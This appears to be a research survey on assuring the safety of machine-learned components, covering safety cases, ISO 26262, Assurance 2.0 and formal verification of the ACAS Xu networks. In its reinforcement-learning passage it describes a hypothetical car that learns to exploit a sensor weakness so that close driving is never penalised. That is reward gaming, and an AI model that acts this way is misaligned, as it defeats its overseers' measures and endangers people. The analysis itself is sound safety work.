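# Safety assurance of machine-learned components in software engineering research

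## Safety cases, safety standards and learned components

Safety assurance is the practice of gathering evidence that a system is acceptably safe and presenting it so that someone else, usually a regulator or a customer, can check it. For software, the practice developed around programmed components, which engineers write line by line. They specify what a component must do, write the code, and check the code against the specification. Many newer systems contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from a model that an algorithm adjusts until its outputs fit examples collected by developers. Software engineering researchers have spent roughly a decade studying how much of the older practice applies to learned components.

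For example, a car with a forward camera may have a learned component, the detector, that marks each place in an image where it finds a pedestrian. A programmed component reads the marks and applies the brakes when a marked person is in the car's path.

### Hazards and the two road-vehicle standards

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Slides hosted by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, define it more narrowly as a system state that, together with worst-case conditions around it, will lead to a loss. A car driving towards a person it has not detected is in such a state, and the loss follows if the person cannot get out of the way. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Engineers reduce risk with mitigations, which can introduce hazards of their own. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* gives the example of an automatic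 system that detects and suppresses fire in a cargo hold. Engineers must then ask how that system might fail and what new dangers it adds to the aircraft. Automatic braking can also add a hazard, because a detector that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian can stop the car in front of a lorry.

Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, separates random hardware errors, such as a failed memory cell, from systematic errors, such as a coding mistake that produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. The functional safety standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262. It is derived from IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic systems, and organises development around the V model, as Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Scalable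 Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

The V shows the order of work. Down the left arm, engineers specify what the vehicle must do, then each subsystem, then each software unit. At the bottom they write the code. Up the right arm they test the units, the assembled subsystems and finally the vehicle, checking each against the specification at the same height on the left. The braking program fits this well. Its specification might read "command full braking within 100 milliseconds of a mark inside stopping distance", which a tester can turn into a test. No one can write such a specification for the detector, because no one can say which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians.

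Safety standards grade functions by how much care they need. ISO 26262 uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which run from A to D. Engineers derive the level from how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation comes up, and how well the driver could still control it. Higher levels require more rigorous methods. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) mention equivalents in other standards, including Safety Integrity Levels, from 1 up to 4, and Design Assurance Levels, from E up to A.

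If a car hits someone because its camera cable breaks, ISO 26262 covers the hazard as a malfunction. But a detector might miss a man in a dark coat at dusk even though the cable, the camera and the code all work as built. As Chen and colleagues point out, ISO 26262 does not address hazards from a function that is simply not good enough. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers these under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The distinction between the two standards is fairly clear for a broken cable but much less so for a learned component. For example, a batch of wrongly labelled training images looks like a systematic error during labelling but like a performance limit once the car is on the road.

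SOTIF work depends on knowing a system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as road type, speed and weather. For a pedestrian detector, Burton wants the ODD described in detail, including the distribution of pedestrian types and the critical scenarios. He also lists a more restrictive ODD among the ways to reduce uncertainty. It is easier to argue that a car is safe if it may drive itself only on dry city streets in daylight than if it may drive itself anywhere, but the restriction also makes the car less useful.

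### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An assurance case does the same for any property, such as security. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) traces the idea to a run of serious accidents in Britain: the Windscale nuclear accident, the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash. These industries already had safety standards, but they were often prescriptive codes, and operators only had to comply with them. A safety case requires the operator to explain why the plant is safe. Railways have worked this way for years, and ISO 26262 makes a safety case compulsory for cars, as *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) notes.

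In outline, with invented figures, a case for the pedestrian detector could read:

- Claim: on dry city streets, in daylight and up to 50 km/h, the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians.
- Argument: the braking function can fail a pedestrian in two ways, by a missed detection or by a late brake, and a subclaim deals with each.
- Subclaim: the detector misses fewer than 1 in 400 pedestrians within braking distance.
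- Evidence: in a test on images of 10,000 pedestrians from such streets, the detector missed 12.
- Assumption: the streets where the car will drive resemble the streets in the test.

A real case has hundreds of such lines, so authors usually draw it as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed one notation for this, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a case study from Britain's assessment of university research, says the York team first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly. The team found that industrial users needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail, and borrowed the idea of a goal hierarchy from requirements engineering. In GSN, a claim is called a goal and is drawn as a rectangle. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how a goal splits into subgoals. Subgoals are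 split further until each can be supported directly by a piece of evidence, which is called a solution and drawn as a circle. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. In the example above, the second line would be the strategy and the fourth the solution. A rival notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, has the same basic structure.

A Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram helps a reviewer look for gaps in a safety argument, but it is much less help in judging the quality of the evidence. Chen and colleagues report that GSN offers limited guidance on whether evidence is sufficient, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

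### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT who studies accidents in software-intensive systems, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) used the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe, and her objection starts from that wording. She wrote in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from about the same time, that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe". Such an argument can be made whether or not the system is safe. People whose goal is to prove safety will concentrate on the evidence that shows it, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Without lying, a team told to show that the detector is safe may choose test streets where it does well, stop testing once the figure looks good, and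 put the awkward cases out of scope.

Her main example is the RAF Nimrod XV230, a military aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to passages from the review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and over £400,000 to produce, but the process was undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) adds that the manufacturers wrote the case, that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and that very few people there knew the document existed. It also reports that officials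 signed the case off during a PowerPoint session, with 40% of the risks not properly closed off or mitigated, including the one that led to the deaths.

Leveson told her audience that the investigation had placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. That is harsher on safety cases than Haddon-Cave's own account, which lists seven factors over three decades, beginning with a poor design in the 1960s and including a history of fuel leaks, heavier use, ageing and budget cuts. The sixth factor is the safety case, which he describes as the best chance to identify the danger and says was wasted. He also calls safety cases "invaluable", and he recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them but rename them "Risk Cases", make them shorter, and write them in-house with front-line crews. The Nimrod accident is good evidence that a worthless safety case can still reassure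 people, but it does little to show that the aircraft would have been safer without the requirement to write one.

The wider evidence is limited on both sides. Leveson's 2011 paper also asserted that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called that a "bold statement". Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety cases. The safety researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the claim that teams only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, describe the same failing in safety activities of every sort, which can give people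 unwarranted reassurance. Confirmation bias is therefore not unique to safety cases, although stating the conclusion at the top of a document does encourage it.

### Assurance 2.0 and its limits

Bloomfield and Rushby accept the diagnosis but keep the safety case. Their remedy, Assurance 2.0, requires the case's authors to search for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. They must search as methodically as engineers search for hazards, and record each defeater with its answer. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as all 10,000 test pedestrians coming from one city. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a trial drive in which the detector missed a whole school party. The authors must then show on closer analysis that the doubt is unfounded, or change the system or the case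 until it no longer applies. Some doubts will remain, which Bloomfield and Rushby allow if the authors know about them and have consciously decided to accept them.

Much of the method consists of closing gaps in the argument. Each step should be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the parent claim must be true. The second line of the example above fails this test because its subclaims cover two failure modes, which establishes safety only if there are no others. The step therefore needs a side claim that no others exist, with its own evidence. That side claim is false, because a child could step out from behind a parked van too close for any brake to prevent a collision. Where authors cannot yet support a side claim, they leave a placeholder in the diagram as a reminder that something is missing.

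Evidence has a stricter test to pass as well. It has to discriminate between the claim and its negation. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The value is near zero for weak evidence, approaches 1 for strong evidence and is negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and the worry is that it really misses 1 in 1,000. A team tests it on 200 pedestrians and it finds them all. A detector as good as claimed would do that 98% of the time, but the worse detector would do it 82% of the time, so the measure is only 0.09. If the detector found all of 10,000 pedestrians, the measure would exceed 0.99. Bloomfield and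 Rushby do not want engineers to calculate such figures in most cases. An informal rating such as "low" or "high" is enough to expose evidence that would have turned up even if the claim were false.

In their longest example, an analyst offers "passed N tests" as evidence that a system is reliable. Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored, so the claim becomes "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". A reviewer then asks whether the test oracle, which decides if a test result is correct, was sound. For a pedestrian detector, the oracle is a set of labels that people have drawn on images. If the labellers overlooked a man in the shadows and the detector also misses him, the test will score the detector's output as correct.

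Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe, perhaps written by a different team. A countercase is easier to make than a safety case because it needs only one strong defeater.

The method goes a long way towards answering Leveson's criticism where the problem is sloppy inference, but it is weaker where people want the system approved. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case would have had trouble recording "fuel may reach a hot pipe in a bay with no fire suppression" as an open defeater and then presenting the case as complete. But the search for defeaters stops when the searchers run out of ideas or patience, and they are often the people who want the approval. The countercase is the strongest safeguard here, but in 2020 it was still only a suggestion, and the method's two developers had yet to carry out their planned evaluation of its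 usefulness. They reported "some success" in training engineers, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between cases written with the method and without it.

The method also does not determine how much confidence a finished case deserves. If every step is deductive and the subclaims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidences in the subclaims, so twenty subclaims at 99% each yield only 82%. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, which found that all 12 proposals it examined for computing such confidence could give implausible results. By the time *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* appeared in 2024, proponents of Assurance 2.0 held that no single measurement can express this confidence. A year later, Chen and colleagues, who build on the framework, still listed measuring confidence and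 handling defeaters and confirmation bias in practice among its limitations.

A record of defeaters would also have needed someone to write down the right one. The mechanics who knew about the Nimrod's leaks had no part in its safety case, and a better notation would not have changed that. Engineers call a system socio-technical when its behaviour depends on people, organisations and rules as well as on machines. The camera car is such a system, because whether it hits a pedestrian depends on its detector and brakes, but also on the workers who label the images, the manager who sets the release date, the technician who realigns the camera after a repair, and the regulator who decides which crashes the company must report. Leveson concludes from this that no one can certify a piece of software as safe in isolation, since software that satisfies its specification can still be unsafe because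 the specification may be wrong for the surrounding system.

### What a test set can support

The detector begins as a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs labelled images through the function and adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the output closer to the labels. No one writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Developers then run the finished model on test data, which are images kept out of training, and measure its error rate, the share of cases it gets wrong.

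In the invented example, the detector missed 12 of 10,000 pedestrians, or 0.12%. If those pedestrians were sampled independently from the streets where the car will drive, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval for the true miss rate of roughly 0.06% to 0.21%, which supports the subclaim of fewer than 1 miss in 400 (0.25%). But an average can hide a much higher miss rate for a particular group. If 40 of the test pedestrians used wheelchairs and 10 of the 12 misses were among them, the detector missed one in four wheelchair users, with the same overall rate of 0.12%.

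Assuming that a detector's errors are independent also causes problems. Burton's sample requirement is that the detector must correctly find each pedestrian in the critical range within any sequence of N images. If it missed 1% of pedestrians in each image, and the misses were independent, it would miss the same person five times in a row once in ten billion. The real probability is higher because a coat that hides a pedestrian in the first image can still hide him in the fifth.

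The hardest condition to maintain is that the test data resemble the data met on the road. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used for training and testing and the data that arrives in operation. It can occur when pedestrians put on hoods in winter or a garage fits a slightly different camera lens. Concept shift is a change in what counts as the correct answer, for instance if the company decides to count electric scooter riders as pedestrians. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey of research, standards and regulation, report that operational data can differ significantly from development data and that the specific effect of such shifts on safety remains unclear. One defence is an out-of-distribution detector, which rejects inputs unlike the training data while the system runs. Another is retraining on new images,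 but this changes the weights, so the earlier test results no longer describe the model in the car.

Burton states the resulting problem semi-formally. A safety engineer would like to show that for all inputs i in the input space I, the model M fulfils its guarantees G under the assumptions A. Perfection is out of reach, so the engineer settles for a high enough probability of success over the inputs that occur in the ODD. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so the team measures some properties P, such as the share of pedestrians found, on a finite number of samples. It then has to argue that the samples represent the ODD and that the properties represent the guarantees. Testing therefore gives an estimate for inputs like those in the sample, although the specification must hold for every input.

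Programmed components have a version of this gap, since nobody tests them on every input either. A 100-by-100-pixel grey image with 256 shades has about 10^24,082 possible forms. But an engineer can read a programmed component's code, see that it treats all distances under 30 metres alike, and conclude that a test at 20 metres is also evidence about its behaviour at 21. An engineer cannot read a detector's weights this way. Ullrich and colleagues note more generally that existing methods for analysing transparent models do not apply directly to a black box.

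Developers also can't simply write a more careful specification, because they turn to machine learning for tasks they are unable to specify. Burton asks how they can then define the conditions under which the result is safe. If they take those conditions from data with the same distribution as the training set, whatever the training set lacks will be missing from the safety requirement too. He does not conclude that learned components can never be safe enough. His scale of difficulty runs from a simple regression that replaces a sensor, at the easy end, to deep neural networks that deal with pedestrians, at the hard end.

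## The 2017 test of ISO 26262 against machine learning

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) of the University of Waterloo in Canada looked for places where a learned component does not fit the standard. The paper covers the first edition, which dates from 2011 and has ten parts. They marked an area as affected if it dealt with software components and a learned component would need different treatment there. They found five such areas, all in the hazard analysis of Part 3 or in Part 6, which covers software development. Their findings come from a careful reading of the standard, and they did not develop a component under it to see where the process would fail.

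### Hazards and faults

The 2011 edition defined a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which left out harm without a malfunction. Salay and colleagues give the example of a driver who stops watching automated steering because they believe it is more capable than it is. The standard does require engineers to address reasonably foreseeable misuse, which could cover the inattentive driver, but Salay and colleagues thought this too simple because automation also changes drivers who use it as intended. Drivers who seldom steer get worse at it, and must then take over in the situations the system cannot handle. They recommended widening the definition to include harmful interactions between people and vehicles. Little of this is specific to machine learning, since a programmed lane-keeping system can also make drivers inattentive. It is relevant because learned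 components make more ambitious driver assistance possible.

Reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward, can produce stranger hazards. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that loses points for driving too close to others. Training might lead the car to exploit a weakness in its sensors, so that they don't register the short distance and it loses no points. But the existing definition already covers this hazard, because it includes harm from faults and a badly designed reward is a fault.

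Engineers who follow the standard must also trace how a fault (a defect) leads to a failure (wrong behaviour). Some faults that seem new are defects in the ordinary software underneath the network, as when a neuron randomly changes its connections while the network is running. Faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set have no counterpart in a programmed component, and Salay and colleagues wanted the standard to require tools made for finding them. They saw nothing new about the resulting failures, because these faults can only raise the error rate and so produce a wrong output for some input, as most software failures do.

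That is true, but the analysis is harder than it sounds. An engineer who knows that a detector misses 0.12% of pedestrians cannot say which ones it will miss, and so cannot say when the car is in danger, as they could with a program found to mishandle distances above 200 metres.

### Whether anyone can specify "pedestrian"

The most serious of the five problems is the use of a training set where the standard expects a specification. Here Salay and colleagues built on *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, who worked at the inspection company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts supplier Bosch and wrote in 2012, soon after the standard came out. Spanfelner and colleagues supplied the argument about the V model, and Salay and colleagues added the pedestrian and some psychology. Put together, it runs like this:

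1. In the V model, a check on the finished software is evidence for the safety goal only if the chain of requirements between the two has no gap.
2. A car that reacts to its surroundings must sort sensor readings into categories that people use, such as "pedestrian".
3. Nobody can state conditions that every pedestrian meets and nothing else does. Psychologists have evidence that rules capture such categories only in part, and that people also need examples.
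4. Developers therefore supply examples, and examples do not settle the right answer for any other input.
5. So the chain has a gap. Reviews and tests below the gap can show that engineers implemented the network and the learning algorithm correctly, but not that the trained result meets the safety goal.

Spanfelner and colleagues show how examples can mislead by drawing a few points that a straight line fits well, although the underlying curve is a sine wave. Adjusting the line's slope cannot turn it into a wave. They also point out that testing every neuron of an untrained network, as code coverage rules would demand, helps little because it would only confirm that each neuron works as a neuron should.

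The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises about specification claim too much. Developers have more than examples to work with, because they can often write a partial specification, a rule that the output must obey for every input even though it does not fix the output. Salay and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, so a detector can discard anything taller. The follow-up report, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, lowers the limit to 8 feet and calls the rule a necessary condition that holds with high likelihood. (A tall man with a child on his shoulders may break it.)

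The report also describes invariants, which are changes to the input that should not change the output. If F is the detector and g shifts the content of an image I one pixel to the right, then F(g(I)) = F(I) should hold for every I. A tester can check this without defining a pedestrian. Adding snow to the image should not change the output either.

Such rules are useful but weak. A detector that never reports a pedestrian would obey both the height limit and the invariants, because it never marks anything over 8 feet and its answer never changes. Ruling it out takes a sufficient condition, which says when the detector must report someone. Salay and Czarnecki offer one: an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is a pedestrian. This omits a person in a wheelchair, which is acceptable in a partial specification. The bigger problem, which they call the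 grounding problem, is that nobody can check the condition against pixels without first specifying "leg" and "arm", which are no easier to specify than "pedestrian". They propose jointed wire-frame models of the body, which people can read and a program can compare with an image, but developers still train these models partly from examples. Partial specifications therefore only narrow the gap in the chain. Other researchers have since tried to fill the gap with requirements based on human vision.

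The argument also makes programmed components look better specified than they are, since the requirements that people write for them are incomplete too. Spanfelner and colleagues give the best example themselves, a 2009 case before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. An airbag's designers had defined "accident" as a certain acceleration. A pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag went off and led to an accident. The specification defined an output for every input, and no coding error caused the accident. ISO 26262 would have helped the engineers show that they had built what they specified, but not that acceleration was the right thing to specify.

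The remaining difference is in what engineers can know beforehand. Airbag engineers can study the range of accelerations that both potholes and accidents can produce, and choose a threshold accordingly. Spanfelner and colleagues argue that with a network trained on examples, nobody can judge the effect of the missing specification in advance, even in theory. The evidence therefore has to come from testing the trained component against the safety goal.

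Spanfelner and colleagues wanted to treat recognition errors much as ISO 26262 already treats random hardware failures, with an accepted rate. For a video system, engineers would list the factors that impair recognition, test combinations of them, and estimate how often the car would violate its safety goal. They would then compare that estimate with the accepted rate and keep monitoring cars in the field.

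Salay and colleagues wanted different rules for different functions. Where engineers can specify a function completely, the standard could require programming. For perception, it should stop requiring a complete specification and instead require partial specifications, written requirements for the training set, and a measure of how well the data cover the possible inputs. They doubted that better data alone could bring the error rate low enough for a high ASIL, so they also asked for fault tolerance. One option is to run two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets and treat disagreement as a warning. This would miss errors that both recognisers make, and there would probably be many of these if both training sets had hardly any wheelchair users.

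### Learning the whole driving task

In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues trained a single network to turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Developers call this end-to-end learning because the network replaces the usual separate components for finding the lane and planning a path.

Part 6 of the standard requires a hierarchy of components, each small enough for a person to understand and check separately. An end-to-end network has layers, but they are general-purpose, and the driving behaviour comes from training. Even if researchers found a region of the network that seemed to detect lanes, retraining on slightly different data could rearrange it arbitrarily. Salay and colleagues also cite a result that an end-to-end system can sometimes need exponentially more training data than one with a programmed architecture.

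Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning and that developers keep learning inside individual components. This was sensible advice for anyone who wanted to comply with ISO 26262 as it stood, but it followed from the way the standard divides up software, and they had no evidence that end-to-end cars crash more. The advice did not settle the question for the industry, where some developers now build driving systems on language models. Even a system that follows the advice can have the same problems as an end-to-end one if a single learned component is very large. The standard limits the size of components, but they concede that the complexity of a learned one is hard to assess.

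### Counting the techniques

Part 6 lists 75 techniques for software development. For each ASIL, the standard highly recommends each technique, recommends it, or makes no recommendation either way. Thirty-four of them apply to single software units and the others to the architecture. Salay and colleagues asked which of the 34 would work for a learned unit inside a programmed architecture, and sorted them into three groups.

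Boundary-value analysis applies to machine learning unchanged. The tester picks inputs at the edge of a range, such as a pedestrian at the limit of braking distance, and does not need to know what is inside the unit. Walk-throughs have to be adapted. Colleagues normally go through the code together to look for mistakes, so for a network they would first need some way to make its behaviour understandable. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes does not apply to a network, which has nothing equivalent.

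About 40% of the unit-level techniques (roughly 14 of the 34), including those for variable names, do not apply to machine learning. The share stayed about the same when Salay and colleagues counted only the techniques that the standard recommends. Many highly recommended techniques apply unchanged, but mostly at the lower Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), where less is at stake.

The 40% is a share of the entries on a list, so it is a poor measure of how much safety is lost. Ten of the 34 entries are design principles, such as "no recursions" and limited use of pointers, that protect against mistakes programmers make in languages like C. Programmers cannot make these mistakes in a network. But the principles also make code easier to understand, and developers had no agreed way to do the same for networks.

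Sorting the techniques also takes judgement, and other researchers sorted some of them differently. For *Automotive safety and machine learning* (2018), Henriksson, Borg and Englund presented two functional safety experts with the 27 unit-level techniques that the standard highly recommends at ASIL D. Henriksson and colleagues counted initialising variables among the techniques that also apply to learned units, because it makes a unit easier to interpret. Salay and Czarnecki rejected the whole group of design principles as too closely tied to programming languages. Following the 2017 analysis, Henriksson and colleagues listed seven techniques as needing adaptation, including the back-to-back test, which compares a model with the code generated from it. Salay and Czarnecki ruled that test inapplicable in the same year. Given these disagreements, the 40% figure is best read as "a large minority".

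The two experts cared more about where the requirements should apply than about the list. They wanted the requirements to cover the network's training and the design of its architecture instead of the finished network. They also thought that whether tests exercise every branch of a network was irrelevant, and wanted to know how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Two interviews are limited evidence, and Henriksson and colleagues presented them as initial results.

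Salay and colleagues proposed writing the standard's requirements in terms of intent. Instead of forbidding reused variable names, the standard could require "accepted clarity increasing techniques", which would also help people who write in less common programming languages. An assessor can quickly find a reused variable name, but to judge whether a network is clear enough, the assessor needs a consensus on which techniques are accepted. A year later, Salay and Czarnecki reported that most good practice in machine learning had not yet reached consensus.

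### What the 2018 report added

The 2018 report covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and it goes through every requirement in Part 6. Salay and Czarnecki also tried to measure what each of two obstacles costs. One is the lack of a specification. The other is that people cannot interpret the implementation. For each ASIL a they computed a score:

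S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over all the methods m of one type, either verification or testing. C(m) is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 if they can't. R(m, a) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. Averaged over the four ASILs, the scores were:

| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
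| Specification, uninterpretable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

An uninterpretable implementation lowers the verification score by about three quarters and hardly affects the testing score, while a missing specification lowers each by about half. A deep network that detects pedestrians has both problems. The report gives no score for that combination, but it cannot exceed the lower figure in each column, 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. Like the count of techniques, the scores do not reflect how many faults a method finds, because they weight each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.

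Much of the rest of the report consists of proposed requirements. Before using machine learning, developers would have to pass a "decision gate" by showing that a programmed component could not do the job acceptably. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a car that must avoid pedestrians. It may only need to detect obstacles within 10 metres, which they say engineers can specify precisely and program. An example from Spanfelner and colleagues suggests that this may not be so easy. A radar-based emergency braking system might mistake a drinks can or a drain cover for a car. Replacing "pedestrian" with "obstacle" makes the specification easier, but someone still has to specify which objects the car should brake for.

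Other proposals deal with training and testing. Developers would collect more data where the risk is higher, and would justify in the safety case any model that is harder to interpret than the task requires. They would also show that the features a model uses are causally related to its output. The average brightness of an image, for example, would not be an acceptable feature for detecting pedestrians, even if it correlated with their presence. Developers would also examine why each test passed or failed, because a detector that relies on zebra crossings may find every pedestrian in the test set and still miss one who crosses elsewhere.

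Salay and Czarnecki also point out that the standard's unit testing requirements treat every failure on the test set as serious, at every ASIL. This is reasonable for a programmed component, because a programmer can correct an error on a known input. A learned component, however, normally fails some of its tests, so each of the 12 missed pedestrians in the earlier example would need its own assessment. Salay and Czarnecki note that a very low failure rate would be acceptable in hardware, a comparison Spanfelner and colleagues had wanted to build on. But they kept the software rule and proposed handling the remaining errors through the architecture around the component. For instance, when the detector has low confidence, the car could fall back on a programmed rule that treats everything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. The fallback depends on an accurate confidence measure, and they warn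 that one common measure becomes less reliable for rare inputs, where a fallback is most needed.

Serna, Diemert and colleagues surveyed newer techniques and matched them to the phases of the V model in *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning* (2020). In 2018, ISO replaced the edition of Part 6 that Salay and colleagues had analysed, and it later addressed learned components in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800. It has also drafted a third edition of Part 6, according to its listing *Road vehicles — Functional safety*. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety company UL expected that edition to adapt Part 6 to machine learning but not to appear before 2027.

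## Formal verification of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a component satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. It requires a written property, which developers lack for "pedestrian". ACAS Xu gives turning instructions to an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. It is a more promising case because engineers can write down much of what it should do.

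The developers of ACAS Xu computed its advice offline and stored it in a lookup table. The table took up over 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored work on this compression, including *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). Earlier safety evidence had come from 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation can't rule out bad advice for inputs it skips. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford University tried to rule out such advice by proof, using an early prototype of the networks. Clark Barrett later gave a keynote at the SE4SafeML workshop.

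### Five numbers in, five scores out

ACAS Xu works from seven quantities:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, in seconds
- the previous advisory

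The developers picked nine values of τ, combined them with the five possible previous advisories, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as input and returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. Each network has 300 units in six hidden layers, and about 13,000 parameters.

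Because every input is a physical quantity, an engineer can describe a type of encounter by giving a range for each number. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties this way. Their third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" is not the best advice. As a formula, for all inputs with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

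the scores y must satisfy

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

This is a partial specification, which rules out one answer and leaves the choice among the other four open.

Katz and colleagues also defined robustness. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advisory for every input x′ with

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

The left side is the largest change in any one input, so all five may change at once, by up to δ each. The definition does not require the advisory at x to be right, so a network that always advised "strong left" would be perfectly robust. A useful network cannot be locally robust everywhere, because its advice has to change somewhere between a distant intruder and a near one. The global version therefore compares scores, requiring each score to differ by at most ε whenever two inputs differ by at most δ. To check this, a verifier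 has to reason about two copies of the network at once, which Katz and colleagues managed only for small networks.

### How Reluplex decides a property

Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes a weighted sum b of its inputs and outputs f = max(0, b). When b is positive, the unit is on and f = b. Otherwise it is off and f = 0. If it were known which units were on, the whole network would reduce to linear equations. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, can decide whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. Reluplex extends simplex to cases where it is not known which units are on.

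1. It negates the property. For the head-on encounter, it looks for an input within the ranges that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score.
2. It writes each weighted sum as a linear equation and each range as a pair of bounds. For every unit it keeps b and f as separate variables, and lets them break the rule f = max(0, b) for the time being.
3. It sets all variables to 0 and uses simplex steps to repair any that lie outside their bounds.
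4. It repairs units that break the rule. This can push other variables out of bounds, which sends it back to step 3.
5. If one unit has needed five repairs, it splits the problem into a case where that unit is on and a case where it is off.
6. Along the way it derives tighter bounds. These can show that a unit must be on, or must be off, which saves a split. They can also contradict each other, and then Reluplex drops the case.

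If the search finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

A network with two hidden units, adapted from the example in *Reluplex*, is small enough to follow by hand. It has one input x. Unit P computes p = x, unit Q computes q = −x, and the output is y = max(0, p) + max(0, q). To check the claim that y stays below 0.5 for all x from 0 to 1, Reluplex searches that range for an x where y is at least 0.5. All variables start at 0, so Reluplex first raises y to 0.5. Since y is the sum of the two units' outputs, it then raises P's output to 0.5. That output must equal max(0, p), so it raises p to 0.5 as well. Since p = x, x must also be 0.5, which makes q = −0.5 and Q's output 0. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample, and Reluplex found it without having to split the problem into cases where a unit is on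 or off.

A proof takes more work. Suppose the claim is that y stays below 1.5 for all x from −1 to 1. Splitting on both units gives four cases:

| P | Q | What follows | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x ≥ 0, y = x | 1 |
| off | on | x ≤ 0, y = −x | 1 |
| on | on | x = 0 | 0 |
| off | off | x = 0 | 0 |

No case reaches 1.5, so the claim is true.

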